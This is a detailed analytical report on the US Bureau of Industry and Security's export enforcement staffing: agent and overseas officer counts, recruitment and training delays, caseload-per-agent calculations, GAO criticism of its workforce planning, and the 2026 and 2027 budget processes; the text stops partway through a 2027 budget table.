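The counts of 11 and 12 export control officers probably differ because the higher one includes an analyst in Ottawa. BIS sent the analyst there in 2022, its first permanent posting of that kind, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress, Fiscal Year 2022*. In March 2024 it still listed the analyst in Canada separately from its officers, who worked in nine places. The June 2025 list has ten cities: Beijing, Hong Kong, New Delhi, Singapore, Frankfurt, Istanbul, Dubai, Helsinki, Taipei and Ottawa. Export Compliance Daily (2024) and Export Compliance Daily's *House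 Bill Would Add Export Control Officers at BIS* (2025) both give 11. The bill, from Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, would require at least 20.

The increase from 12 officers to 25 is harder to explain. The administration's 2026 request proposed adding 18 officers, for a total of 30, but Congress gave BIS less than it wanted. If BIS received funding for 13 of the 18, the 25 would be funded posts, some of which may still be empty. Alternatively, Kessler's broader wording could include analysts and support staff. The first explanation is more likely, because *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*, a summary by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes 40 more Export Control Officers, exactly the difference between 25 and 65.

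Adding the overseas officers to the number of agents could count some people twice. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Criminal Investigator Job in Washington, DC* (2026) is a vacancy notice for an investigator in the division that runs the overseas programme. That person would have an agent's job title but would not work in the Office of Export Enforcement, which runs the field offices.

The same problem affects the figure of 290 agents requested for 2027. Kessler's figures imply 370 new enforcement positions. Roll Call described 290 agents and 23 support specialists, and the law firm's summary lists another 57 posts for generating leads and prosecuting cases. These add up to 370 without counting the 40 jobs abroad separately. Another law firm's analysis, Sheppard Mullin's *More Guards, No Guides*, puts the agents and the overseas officers in a single item of $151.9 million. So BIS is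 probably counting at least some of the 40 officers among the 290 agents.

Officers abroad spend much of their time on end-use checks. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025. The officers did about 88 per cent of them, or roughly 135 for each of 12 officers. Agents from the United States do some of the rest on temporary trips under the Sentinel Program. These trips let BIS reach countries where it has no officer, but they take agents away from their cases at home.

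The posts in Helsinki and Taipei began as temporary jobs under the Ukraine supplement. In its 2025 request, BIS warned that it would have to abandon both without more money. Congress froze the budget, but both cities were on the June 2025 list, so BIS evidently found the money elsewhere. This is a reason to treat its warnings about the effects of a refused increase with some caution.

### From an appropriation to a working agent

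Once Congress has provided the money, filling a new agent's job takes several steps. BIS set the one-week application period in its notices. The other times are rough estimates of what is typical in federal law enforcement recruitment, and actual times vary a good deal between candidates.

| Step | What happens | Rough time |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising | BIS publishes a notice and takes applications | 1 week |
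| Selection | Candidates take tests, and experts review their résumés | 1 to 3 months |
| Clearance | Background investigation, medical and drug test | Several months, sometimes over a year |
| Academy | Basic course for criminal investigators in Glynco, Georgia | About 12 weeks |
| Experience | Casework alongside senior agents | A year or more |

The security clearance is the main cause of delay. Agents need access to top secret intelligence, and BIS does not let a new agent start until the background investigation is complete. A candidate who already holds the right clearance can save months, and one who has completed the Glynco course or an equivalent does not have to repeat it. BIS can therefore add agents fastest by hiring investigators from other federal agencies. This adds less to the government's total capacity than to BIS's, especially if the investigators were already working on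 smuggling cases at the FBI or Homeland Security Investigations.

The Salt Lake City job notice was open from 3 to 10 June 2026. If BIS took two months to choose an applicant who was a veteran with several years of police experience, and the clearance took six more, the veteran would start in February 2027 and finish the academy in May, almost 16 months after President Trump signed the 2026 appropriation on 23 January 2026. An applicant who already had a clearance and the training could have started in August 2026.

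On that timetable, if Congress provided money in early 2027 for the 290 agents in the latest request, few new agents would finish training before 2028.

The administration had planned for faster hiring. It expected 226 new positions to provide 176 full-time equivalents in 2026, or 78 per cent of a year each. For that, the average recruit would have had to start around 20 December 2025, a month before the appropriation became law. Even if all 226 had started on the day it was signed, they could have provided only about 155 full-time equivalents by the end of September.

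Other rules limit who can become an agent. Most people must join before they turn 37, although veterans and people who have held similar federal jobs can be older. Agents must accept a transfer to any of the bureau's offices, and BIS will not pay for a recruit's move. But the pay is good. The Salt Lake City job offers $109,383 to $142,199, plus 25 per cent for being available outside normal hours, or roughly $137,000 to $178,000 in all. A shortage of applicants is unlikely to limit hiring. Dunlap expected "thousands" of people to apply if Congress paid for new jobs.

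BIS can shorten the selection process by using direct-hire authority, which lets it hire without ranking applicants or giving preference to veterans. BIS says it advertised the job of special agent in charge this way. Direct hiring does not speed up the background investigation or remove the training requirement.

The academy course at Glynco trains criminal investigators in general, so graduates still have to learn which items need a licence, how exporters file their paperwork and how buyers hide behind front companies. The Salt Lake City job is at grade 13 of the federal pay scale, the full performance level for the post, and requires at least a year of experience equivalent to grade 12. Federal staff normally spend at least a year in a grade before promotion, so somebody who joined at grade 11 would normally need at least two years to reach grade 13.

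Experienced agents do much of the training. Their duties include teaching junior colleagues how to conduct interviews, take statements, seize goods and apply export law. About 150 existing agents can manage to train about 44 recruits. The 193 recruits originally requested would have outnumbered them, and casework would probably have slowed before speeding up.

Adding agents would also give supervisors more to do. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found in 2023 that BIS had adequate procedures for training agents but kept poor track of their firearms qualifications. One field office had reported that it met the firearms requirement when its agents had actually received a waiver. The Inspector General recommended central monitoring. It also found problems with how BIS followed up on its internal inspections. One inspection identified 11 failures to comply with the rules, and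 the inspected office's reply did not address six of them. BIS had well under 150 agents when these problems occurred, and they would be harder to catch in a larger force.

### Vacancies, departures and hiring in 2026

About 20 of the bureau's 52 vacancies at the end of fiscal 2024 were in Export Enforcement, but it is unclear how many of those were agents' jobs. Some vacancies are normal in any organisation, particularly where a replacement may need months to get a clearance. Export Enforcement's vacancy rate was a modest 8 per cent, and filling every vacancy would have helped much less than the increases BIS later requested.

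The vacancy rate would have been higher without the 26 temporary enforcement staff whom BIS kept on after the Ukraine supplement. Of these, 24 were Kendler's 14 agents and ten analysts and support staff. Congress had allowed simpler hiring rules, but the agents still needed clearances and training.

GAO's figures stop in September 2024, so they miss the departures of 2025, when the new administration was encouraging federal employees to resign. A mass exit before mid-2025 is unlikely, because the bureau had about 150 agents then. But both counts are rough, so it could have lost ten or so agents by that point, and the mid-2025 count doesn't cover the rest of the year. The bureau could also have lost experience without a drop in headcount if recruits replaced veterans.

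Some senior people did leave. Dunlap was no longer running the Los Angeles office by July 2025. In February 2026 BIS was seeking a director to lead all of its agents, according to its notice *Director Office of Export Enforcement* (2026). It also advertised for a deputy in *Deputy Director, Office of Export Enforcement Job in Washington, DC*. The notices do not explain why the jobs were open, but the office was seeking a director just as it had to plan its largest expansion in years.

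Good evidence suggests that BIS began recruiting soon after the 2026 appropriation became law. A month later, David Peters, the assistant secretary for export enforcement, told a House subcommittee in prepared testimony that hiring would be a priority (Peters, *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, 2026). In early April the trade publication Global Investigations Review reported a "hiring spree", according to Gibson Dunn's *Matt Axelrod Speaks to GIR About BIS Hiring Spree* (2026). Axelrod, who held Peters's job under President Biden, expected more agents to lead to more investigations. The notices for Washington and Salt Lake City followed in April and June.

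In its annual report, BIS listed "a major ramp-up in Export Enforcement personnel" among its successes of 2026, but did not say how many people it had hired. When Kessler testified in July, he gave the number of funded positions and said that enforcement resources were still "spread too thin". The advertisements show that BIS was trying to recruit, but not how many agents had started work. Given the usual delays, many of the people it chose in 2026 will still have been waiting for a clearance or training at Glynco in early December.

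## Cases per agent and how the bureau works out the staff it needs

BIS justified its request for 193 more agents in fiscal 2026 by comparing caseloads. It said its field agents handled an average of 23 cases each, while FBI and Homeland Security Investigations (HSI) agents on similar work handled 6 to 10. The new agents would more than double the force, but they would bring caseloads down to a similar level only if BIS opened hardly any extra cases. BIS has not published the data behind either caseload figure, and in mid-2025 it had no long-term staffing plan that could be used to check the request.

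### The calculation

In its 2026 submission, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that the extra agents would cut the average to "approximately 6 to 10" cases per agent. It did not show its calculation, but this can be reconstructed from other figures in the submission. About 150 agents with 23 cases each have 3,450 cases in total. Another 193 agents would bring the force to 343 and lower the average to 10.1 cases.

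That only just reaches the top of the range. An average of eight cases per agent would require 431 agents, and an average of six would require 575. BIS may have calculated its request from the figure of ten, although it does not say so.

The executive summary of the same submission gives a higher workload of 26 cases per agent, plus 19 leads, which are tips or suspicions that may become cases. The table repeats the calculation with each starting figure.

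| Workload per agent | Total for 150 agents | Each, with 343 agents | Agents needed for 10 each | Agents needed for 6 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 cases | 3,450 | 10.1 | 345 | 575 |
| 26 cases | 3,900 | 11.4 | 390 | 650 |
| 26 cases and 19 leads | 6,750 | 19.7 | 675 | 1,125 |

If the true figure is 26, BIS would have needed about 240 more agents, not 193, to reach an average of ten. The last row overstates the problem, because an agent can dismiss many leads quickly and the FBI and HSI range covers only cases.

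BIS does not explain why it used both 23 and 26 cases per agent. It probably calculated the two averages at different times or counted cases differently. The lower figure is for "field agents", but including the whole force would not explain the higher one, because supervisors and headquarters staff who carry few cases would lower the average.

Congress has since provided money for roughly 194 agents, enough to bring the original 3,450 cases to about 18 per agent. The 2027 request, which Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg put at 290 more agents, would reduce that to about seven. Both figures use the mid-2025 caseload because BIS has not published a newer one. In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that his enforcement officials had more cases and leads than their counterparts at peer agencies, but he gave no figures.

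### Whether the agencies' cases are comparable

BIS does not define a case or give a source for the range of 6 to 10, and outsiders would struggle to check it. When GAO compared the agencies in 2012, the FBI classified its staffing for export control work and HSI did not publish its figures. Until shortly before then, neither had a system for fully tracking the time its agents spent on export control cases. BIS was the only agency that assigned all its investigators to export controls.

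Older figures for HSI as a whole allow a rough check of BIS's range. The Congressional Research Service (2015) reported that HSI had nearly 6,000 special agents in its domestic offices and had opened 120,000 domestic investigations between the start of fiscal 2012 and early 2015, or about six per agent each year. If each took between 12 and 20 months, an agent would have 6 to 10 open at once, which matches BIS's range. But most of those investigations had nothing to do with exports. HSI's parent agency estimated that export control investigations took two to three years on average. An agent who opened six of those a year would have 12 to 18 open at once, so the range is right only if HSI's export specialists open fewer cases than their colleagues.

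BIS cases may also be smaller. The bureau can close a case with a warning letter or a civil penalty, and it issues far more warning letters than it wins convictions. The FBI, by contrast, told GAO that it did export control work partly to gain intelligence that might lead to stronger cases. An agent with 20 minor cases may therefore have no more work than one with eight long conspiracy cases.

Joint investigations also complicate the comparison. All three agencies can investigate illegal exports of dual-use items, and they often do so together. In 2012 the FBI's San Jose office aimed to conduct 90 per cent of its export control investigations jointly with HSI's parent agency and Commerce. GAO thought the two agencies' totals for arrests, indictments and convictions probably included some of the same cases. If each agency counts a joint investigation as a full case, BIS's average will include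 cases in which the FBI does most of the work. This probably matters most for the BIS agents who work at borrowed desks in FBI offices.

The FBI and HSI range may also be out of date, since BIS does not say which period it covers. The Niskanen Center's *The impact of reassigning 6,700 federal workers to immigration* describes how the 2025 focus on immigration drew FBI resources away from other work. Export specialists who stayed in their jobs may have taken over cases from colleagues, or their offices may have opened fewer cases.

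A caseload of 23 is more than twice the top of the range, and only large differences in counting could explain the whole gap. BIS agents probably have less time for each case than agents elsewhere. An agent with 23 cases can spend a little over two weeks a year on each, and one with ten can spend about five weeks. But the difference in actual workload is probably smaller than the difference in case counts.

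### Which agents carry cases

The figure of 3,450 is based on all 150 agents carrying a full caseload, but some supervise instead. The nine field offices have two supervisors each and the three resident offices have one each, 21 in all. If no supervisors carry cases, the other 129 agents have 2,967 cases between them. The true number is probably lower still, since some agents work at headquarters.

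If all 193 recruits took cases, the average would fall to 9.2 cases per agent instead of 10.1. But a force of 343 would need more supervisors, and if the share of supervisors stayed the same, the average would be 10.1.

Agents who do carry cases also lose time to end-use checks abroad. In September 2024 Axelrod said agents make these trips because too few officers are posted overseas, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Wish List Includes More Agents Overseas, Better Analytical Tools, Official Says* (2024). In a February 2025 review of firearms exports, GAO recommended that Commerce address gaps in personnel and potentially conflicting duties in its end-use monitoring. Posting more officers abroad could give agents at home more time for investigations, even if their caseloads stayed the same.

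The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General reported in 2023 that BIS supervisors formally reviewed every open case twice a year and that the bureau kept its case inventory in an electronic system. BIS could use that system to publish the number of open cases by type, age and office. Those figures would show whether a typical agent has 23 serious investigations or a few serious ones and many minor ones.

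### What more agents would do to the caseload

The most doubtful assumption is that the number of cases would stay the same. BIS wrote that heavy caseloads kept its agents from addressing many potential violations, so new agents would presumably take up some of those violations.

In February 2026 Peters told Congress that more resources would bring more investigative leads and more proactive investigations. Dunlap, the former head of the Los Angeles field office, expected that a larger budget would let BIS investigate more exporters, according to Export Compliance Daily. BIS expects the 2027 increase to produce more major enforcement cases, according to Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

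The existing leads alone could keep the average caseload high. BIS had about 2,850 leads, or 19 per agent. If half became cases, 343 agents would have 4,875 cases in total, or about 14 each. If all of them did, the average would be about 18.

BIS is also unlikely to run out of exports to examine. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2026), its officers carry out post-shipment checks on less than 1 per cent of the items exported to China and Hong Kong each year. Most of the other shipments may be lawful, but more checks would almost certainly produce more leads.

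If 343 agents averaged 14 cases each, they would be investigating about 4,800 cases, some 1,350 more than before. That may be a better use of the money than giving each existing case more time, so an average of 14 would not mean that the new agents had failed. BIS could also reach an average of ten without hiring anyone, by closing weak cases and ignoring new leads. In 2012 GAO warned that counting arrests and convictions might encourage agents to pursue less significant investigations. A target for cases per agent has a related weakness, because it gives a small paperwork violation the same weight as a billion-dollar smuggling scheme.

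The caseload figures therefore support hiring more agents, but they do not show that 193 is the right number. To work that out, BIS would need to decide how many more violations it wants to investigate and estimate how long each investigation takes.

### The staffing assessments of 2016 and 2024

A staffing estimate normally starts with the amount of work expected. If an enforcement unit expects to complete 600 investigations a year and each takes 450 hours, it needs 270,000 hours of labour, or 150 people working 1,800 hours a year each. GAO considers the time per task essential to the analysis. Under federal guidance, agencies should generally plan their workforces two to three years ahead.

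BIS last assessed the staff it needs across the whole bureau in June 2016, according to GAO. The assessment covered what staff did, how often they did it and how long it took, and recommended a path for growth from fiscal 2018 to fiscal 2022. But GAO found no mention of the plan in budget requests after fiscal 2017, the year before the plan was due to start. Officials could not confirm whether the bureau had used it after that, because the employees who had worked on it had left.

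BIS has since planned staffing for parts of the bureau. In August 2021 the consulting firm Deloitte delivered an assessment with workload and staffing estimates for the new supply chain office, OICTS, which received most of the bureau's new positions after 2013. The assessment did not cover Export Enforcement or Export Administration, the units that control exports, so they had no current staffing study.

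BIS has also used trade data to decide where agents should work. GAO's 2012 report describes a study in which the bureau looked at the volume of exports from different areas and the kinds of technology involved. It chose Atlanta, Cincinnati, Phoenix and Portland as the best places for new field offices, but did not yet have budget approval to open them. BIS now has agents in all four cities, although only Phoenix has a full field office. The study dealt with where to put agents, which is easier to work out than how many the country needs.

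In March 2024 Commerce policy staff wrote what BIS called a workload assessment. They described growing demands on the bureau and called for more enforcement and technical experts. BIS told GAO that the proposed staffing numbers came from a model that used current workload, forecasts of demand and gaps in staffing. GAO asked for the analysis, but the material it received did not include the model or clearly explain how BIS had worked out its needs. GAO did not publish the proposed numbers because BIS described them as highly preliminary.

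That month, BIS sent Congress a budget request for 2025 that proposed only seven new enforcement positions. The bureau's finance office compiles the budget requests, and a different office wrote the assessment. The model may have influenced the much larger request a year later, but BIS has published nothing that connects the two.

GAO reviewed the budget requests for 2015 to 2025, so its criticism that BIS could not document its staffing numbers does not cover the 2026 request. That request was more open in that BIS gave a ratio outsiders could test.

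### Why the workload measures do not give a staffing number

BIS gave GAO figures on how its work changed between 2013 and 2023, and officials said such measures were critical to understanding the volume and complexity of what staff do.

| Activity | 2013 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 | +53% |
| Decisions on whether a transaction needed a licence | 2,222 | 3,411 | +54% |
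| Additions to the Entity List | 185 | 465 | +151% |
| Requests to classify items under the control rules | 5,577 | 3,700 | −34% |
| Reviews of which agency controls an item | 1,203 | 191 | −84% |
| End-use checks | 1,033 | 1,509 | +46% |
| Preventive enforcement actions and cases leading to charges | 1,403 | 1,846 | +32% |

The first five rows cover Export Administration's work, and the last two cover Export Enforcement's. GAO found the figures useful for tracking trends, but they do not show how long each task takes or how many people it needs, so adding the rows together would not measure the total workload. For example, BIS processed 13,161 more licence applications in 2023 than in 2013 but did 1,012 fewer reviews to decide which agency controls an item. If one such review took as long as ten applications, the fall in reviews would offset more than three-quarters of the extra work from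 applications.

Preventive actions and charged cases rose by 32 per cent while Export Enforcement positions rose by 44 per cent, so the number per position fell from 8.2 to 7.5. This fall does not necessarily mean that BIS had more than enough new staff, because many of the positions were still empty in 2023 and the measure counts only what staff managed to do. An overstretched unit would detain fewer shipments and send fewer warning letters, which would make its workload look lighter. The table also has no row for open cases, so it cannot show whether the average of 23 was unusual for BIS or had been normal for years.

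Claims about growth also don't establish how many people the bureau should hire. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that the bureau's national security workload had increased drastically since 2010 while funding had stayed mostly stagnant. The increased workload is a good reason to look at staffing again. The report also found that the bureau had not fully used the enforcement powers it already had, and hiring more agents would not by itself correct that.

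### Why BIS plans one year at a time

BIS officials told GAO that "volatility in the fiscal environment" and the bureau's recent focus on other sources of money, such as the Ukraine supplement, discouraged them from forecasting beyond the annual budget request. Instead, they choose the most critical needs each year and ask Congress to fund them.

A workforce plan would be useful to BIS even though its funding has been unpredictable, with $20 million withheld in 2025. The plan would estimate how many people the work requires, and that number does not change when Congress provides less money. It would also help BIS decide which jobs to fill first when it receives a smaller increase than it wanted, as in 2026. BIS already has to make hiring decisions that reach beyond a single budget, because new agents take so long to recruit and train.

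Other parts of the Commerce Department have had similar trouble. In 2023 GAO recommended that one of them develop a comprehensive workforce plan, although it already used models to allocate its staff.

GAO recommended in June 2025 that BIS develop a long-term workforce plan, and Commerce agreed. But in December 2025 the department told GAO that it did not intend to respond further to any of the report's recommendations. In April 2026 GAO still considered the recommendation valid and listed it as open. Kessler did not mention a workforce plan in his prepared testimony that July, when he asked Congress to fund 370 more enforcement positions, though BIS may have started one without telling GAO.

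## The 2026 budget

In May 2025 the Trump administration asked Congress for $303 million for BIS, $112 million more than the 2025 appropriation, in a budget that would have cut the Commerce Department overall by about a fifth. The House committee agreed to the full amount and the Senate committee to $211 million. The law that President Trump signed on 23 January 2026 gave BIS $235 million, $68 million less than requested. The entire reduction was in funding for Export Enforcement, which received 52 of the 226 new positions requested.

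### Why the administration made an exception for BIS

The House bill gave the Commerce Department $10.1 billion, which was $264 million less than in 2025 but $2 billion more than President Trump had requested, according to Axios' *House GOP releases Commerce-Justice-Science bill* (2025). His request was therefore about $8.1 billion, 22 per cent less than in 2025. The Economic Development Administration, which makes grants to struggling areas, would have gone from $468 million to $30 million. The International Trade Administration, which helps American companies sell abroad, would have lost $191 million, the same amount as the entire BIS appropriation.

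Besides increasing BIS's budget, the request would have raised that of the US Trade Representative by 28 per cent and that of the US Marshals Service by $326 million. The administration was broadly willing to spend more on policing trade and crime, and less on promoting business. BIS presented its increase as part of the president's America First Trade Policy, which treats trade as a matter of national security.

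The bureau also supported the president's tariff policy by conducting Section 232 investigations, which in 2025 covered eight groups of imports, including cars, copper, medicines and semiconductors. But the request included no extra positions for this work or for a planned programme to screen American investment in China. The plan was to add many more agents, while Export Administration would become "leaner" and drop licence requirements that it considered unnecessary.

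### What the $112 million was for

Almost 95 per cent of the increase, $106 million, was for Export Enforcement. It would have paid for 193 special agents and 18 more Export Control Officers. BIS justified the number of special agents by its agents' caseloads. The other 15 of the 226 positions were presumably for analysts and support staff. The remaining $6 million of the increase was for 19 engineers, chemists and biologists in Export Administration.

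| Unit | New positions | Increase ($ million) | Cost per new position | Average budget per position in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement | 226 | 106 | $469,000 | $348,000 |
| Export Administration | 19 | 6 | $316,000 | $340,000 |
| Total | 245 | 112 | $457,000 | $326,000 |

The new enforcement positions look expensive at $469,000 each, 35 per cent above the existing average. BIS did not break the sum down, but pay and benefits probably account for no more than half of it. A new agent also needs a background investigation, a car, a weapon and somewhere to work.

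Officers abroad cost more than agents at home. The House committee set aside $2 million to support officers in Taiwan and Finland, which is $1 million per officer if each post has one. At that rate, the 18 new officers would have cost $18 million, leaving about $423,000 for each of the other 208 positions.

Rising costs may explain more of the gap. The Biden administration's requests had included a separate sum for higher pay, rents and overheads, but the 2026 request held the budget for the existing 585 positions at its 2024 level. BIS had earlier estimated that the same work would cost $18.2 million more by 2025. It would have had to cover that cost, most likely by hiring more slowly than it had told Congress. If the entire $18.2 million had come out of the enforcement increase, about $390,000 would have remained for each new position.

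The request for technical specialists, by contrast, was too small. Agents need these specialists' help even to apply for warrants. BIS said it needed at least 19 more to keep "a similar personnel ratio" to the existing one of 33 specialists for about 150 investigators, or one to 4.5. But adding 19 would have meant 52 specialists for 343 investigators, or one to 6.6. Keeping the old ratio would have taken about 42 more specialists, over twice as many as BIS requested. The shortage could have delayed cases while agents waited for a specialist.

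### The arguments for and against

Kessler argued for the request before a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee in June 2025. Axios reported that he described it as a matter of national security in the global AI race and said nearly 200 agents around the country would help bring charges against people who send American technology to adversaries. BIS also predicted that more agents would lead to more large penalties.

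The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported him. Dorsey (2025), in *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge*, argued that the government could cut failing programmes and still spend more on ones that protect the country. The bureau had 585 employees, compared with 2,278 at the International Trade Administration. A single Export Control Officer covered all of South-East Asia and Australia, a region central to chip smuggling. The bureau's computer systems dated from 2006 and 2008. In fiscal 2023 it had processed licence applications worth $220.5 billion, more than 1,000 times its budget.

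Dorsey's point about South-East Asia is good, because the request would have paid for more officers abroad. Much of the rest of the argument supports spending that the request did not propose. Export Administration handles licence applications, and the 19 people it would have received were all to support enforcement. The request contained no programme increase for computer systems. The $220.5 billion is the value of what companies asked to export, much of it harmless, so it is a poor measure of what the bureau protects. The headline figure is also wrong. The increase was $112 million, and Dorsey may have confused it with the $122 million of the proposed appropriation that would not have expired at the end of the year.

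Few people argued directly against the increase. Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, the senior Democrat on the subcommittee that heard Kessler, supported it but said export controls alone would not win the AI race. She objected that the same budget would reduce research funding. The budget proposed cutting the National Science Foundation's spending on chip research by 54 per cent and its spending on bringing new chip developments to market by 28 per cent.

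Some companies and experts objected to export controls themselves, arguing that they shut American firms out of a huge market and push China to develop its own technology. If they are right, better enforcement could make both problems worse. But that is mainly an argument for changing the rules. As long as Congress and the president keep the rules, weak enforcement gives an advantage to companies that break them.

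The better argument for a smaller increase was that BIS had no current staffing plan and its 150 agents would have struggled to train 193 recruits at once. Neither appropriations committee made this argument.

### Two committees, $92 million apart

| Step | Date | BIS funding ($ million) | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| President's request | May 2025 | 303 | – |
| House subcommittee | 15 July 2025 | 303 | – |
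| Senate committee | 17 July 2025 | 211 | 19–10 |
| House committee | 10 September 2025 | 303 | 34–28 |
| Final law | 23 January 2026 | 235 | House 397–28, Senate 82–15 |

The full House committee postponed its July session until after the August recess, as Communications Daily's *House Appropriations FY26 NTIA Funding Bill Report Directs Changes to Broadband Programs* (2025) reported. It approved the bill in September, according to fedbudgetguy's budget newsletter, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (C-J-S)*.

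The Republican majority on the House Appropriations Committee wrote in its report on the bill, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), that it wanted to shrink the government and had limited increases to a few national interests, including countering China. It gave BIS a 59 per cent increase, compared with 9 per cent for the Drug Enforcement Administration and 6 per cent for federal prisons. A year earlier the same committee had proposed cutting BIS by 2 per cent. The bureau's workload cannot have changed that much in the meantime, so the president's request probably explains most of the reversal.

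House Appropriations Committee Democrats criticized the bill as a whole, saying in *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies* that it would eliminate thousands of federal agent and analyst positions. BIS would have been hiring agents while other agencies lost them.

The Senate Appropriations Committee approved $211 million for BIS, "well below" what the bureau wanted, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Senate Funding Bill Has Smaller Budget Hike for BIS Than House Version*. A dispute about the FBI's headquarters had delayed the vote by a week. The committee gave no specific reason for the BIS figure in its *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2026* (2025), saying only that it had balanced competing priorities with limited resources.

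Limited resources alone are a weak explanation for the Senate's figure for BIS, because the Senate bill was about $2.9 billion larger than the House one. The senators chose to spend more of it elsewhere, such as on the Economic Development Administration, which would have received $426 million, against $324.5 million in the House bill. The Senate's $211 million for BIS was a 10.5 per cent increase, but it would have left almost nothing for new agents, because BIS had estimated that its existing work would cost $209.2 million in 2025.

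### The directives

Both committees attached instructions to the money. The most drastic came from the House committee, which directed BIS to cancel every licence to sell to Huawei, the Chinese telecoms company, or to SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, and to report back within 30 days of the bill becoming law. It also told BIS to control exports of everything on a White House list of "critical and emerging" technologies. But it urged caution about limiting sales to allies, because Chinese alternatives to American AI technology were improving.

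The Senate committee was more interested in how BIS enforces the rules. On 10 July it adopted an amendment supporting payments to people who report illegal exports of advanced chips (Export Compliance Daily, *Senate Panel Backs BIS Whistleblower Program, Eyes BIS Budget Increase*, 2025). BIS could already reward informers, but the senators wanted a formal scheme that would protect whistleblowers' identities and pay them only after a successful case. They gave the Commerce Department 120 days to propose one and estimate its cost. They also asked for a report on work with allies to keep controlled goods from Russia, and told BIS to continue teaching small exporters the rules.

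Committee instructions are not law, although agencies usually follow them unless the final explanatory statement overrides them. The bureau's paragraph in the enacted text, as the U.S. House of Representatives passed it, contains no condition about Huawei, SMIC or whistleblowers. Elsewhere in the act, Congress renewed a long-standing ban that prevents BIS from spending money to require certain export licences for firearms, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act, 2026*.

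The senators also complained that the Commerce Department had not submitted the substantive spending plan for 2025 that the law required. In response, they reduced the department's freedom to transfer money between accounts. The complaint was about the whole department, but it probably weakened the case for the bureau's request for a 59 per cent increase.

### The shutdown and the late start

The shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 lasted 43 days, according to the Consortium of Social Science Associations' *Analysis of the Final FY 2026 CJS Appropriations Bills* (2026). Other counts give 42 days because they leave out 12 November, when the president signed a continuing resolution that ran to 30 January 2026. The resolution held BIS at its 2025 funding level. It did the same for three other trade agencies in the CJS bill, as the Congressional Research Service's *Trade-Related Agencies* describes.

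The shutdown's effect on investigations is harder to judge than the delay it caused to licence reviews. Law enforcement agents normally keep working without pay during a shutdown, but they depend on licensing specialists and lawyers who may be furloughed, and recruitment usually stops.

The president signed the larger budget 114 days into the fiscal year, when almost a third of the year had passed. The law still gave BIS $235 million for the full year. If the bureau had been spending at its old rate of $191 million a year, it had used about $60 million by then and had $175 million left for just over eight months, a rate of $255 million a year.

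BIS could not have spent all of this money on hiring agents by September, because recruiting takes too long and each new agent would also need a salary the following year. But it could buy vehicles and equipment or pay for training, and $94 million of the appropriation did not expire. The late start therefore delayed the expansion more than it reduced it.

### How Congress arrived at $235 million

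House and Senate negotiators worked on the final package for weeks, according to E&E News' *Congress unveils final energy, environment spending bills*. They settled on a figure for BIS that was $24 million above the Senate's, about a quarter of the way from the Senate's figure to the House's.

Members of both parties defended the increase in similar terms. Senate Republicans said in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Bill Summary and Highlights* that it would improve enforcement and keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries. House Democrats called the bureau's national security mission "critical" in the House Appropriations Committee Democrats' *FY26 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Summary*. These reasons support giving BIS more money, but they do not explain why the increase should be $44 million rather than $20 million or $112 million.

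Negotiators probably held down BIS's funding to help pay for other agencies in the bill. President Trump had proposed to increase BIS's budget while cutting those agencies, but Congress refused most of the cuts. The final CJS bill was $15 billion above the president's budget, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce, Justice and Science Bill*. The International Trade Administration received $562 million and the Economic Development Administration received $466 million, each about $142 million more than in the House bill. The final total was only $1.2 billion above the House version, so negotiators had to reduce other spending to pay for these additions.

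The administration accepted less than the full $303 million. It formally supported the package, partly because it reduced overall spending by $2 billion, according to the law firm Steptoe (2026).

### What the law paid for

The table compares the request with the figures that Kessler later gave for Export Enforcement.

| | 2024 | 2026 request | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export Enforcement budget ($ million) | 86 | 192 | 122 |
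| Export Enforcement positions | 247 | 473 | 299 |
| Budget per enforcement position | $348,000 | $406,000 | $408,000 |
| Rest of BIS ($ million) | 105 | 111 | 113 |

Export Enforcement received $70 million less than the administration had requested, while the other two units together received about $2 million more than requested. Enforcement still received $36 million of the $44 million increase.

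BIS got about a third of the extra money requested but under a quarter of the extra positions. The $36 million increase works out to $692,000 for each of the 52 new positions, far above the $469,000 in the request. The new jobs had probably not become that much more expensive. At the requested price, they would have cost about $24 million, leaving $12 million for the rising cost of the 247 positions BIS already had, which the request had left out. A small increase funds proportionately fewer new agents than a large one because the existing staff's pay rises come out of it first.

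It is also doubtful that BIS could hire all 19 technical specialists. Two years of inflation at 3 per cent would have absorbed over $6 million of the $8 million increase for the rest of the bureau. The request for the specialists was $6 million, so the remaining money would have covered only about five of them unless BIS made savings elsewhere.

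## The 2027 budget

In April 2026 the Trump administration asked Congress for $450 million for BIS in fiscal 2027, $215 million more than the year before. The House Appropriations Committee approved the full amount on 13 May, by 32 votes to 28, and Senate appropriators released a draft bill with $414.2 million for BIS on 12 November. Neither bill had become law by early December, so BIS was still funded at its 2026 level under a continuing resolution due to expire on 11 December.

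### What the administration asked for

The request would give BIS a total of 1,077 positions, including those it already has. Some law firms' summaries mistakenly treated all 1,077 as additional jobs. The new jobs BIS described add up to 448, which implies about 629 existing positions.

The table divides the increase by purpose. The amounts for agents, engineers and Section 232 staff come from Sheppard Mullin and Kessler. The other two are what remains of each unit's increase after subtracting those amounts, with the increases as listed in the White House's *Department of Commerce* (2026), the detailed appendix to the president's budget.

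| Purpose | New positions | Increase ($ million) | Cost per new position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, overseas officers and support staff | 313 | 151.9 | $485,000 |
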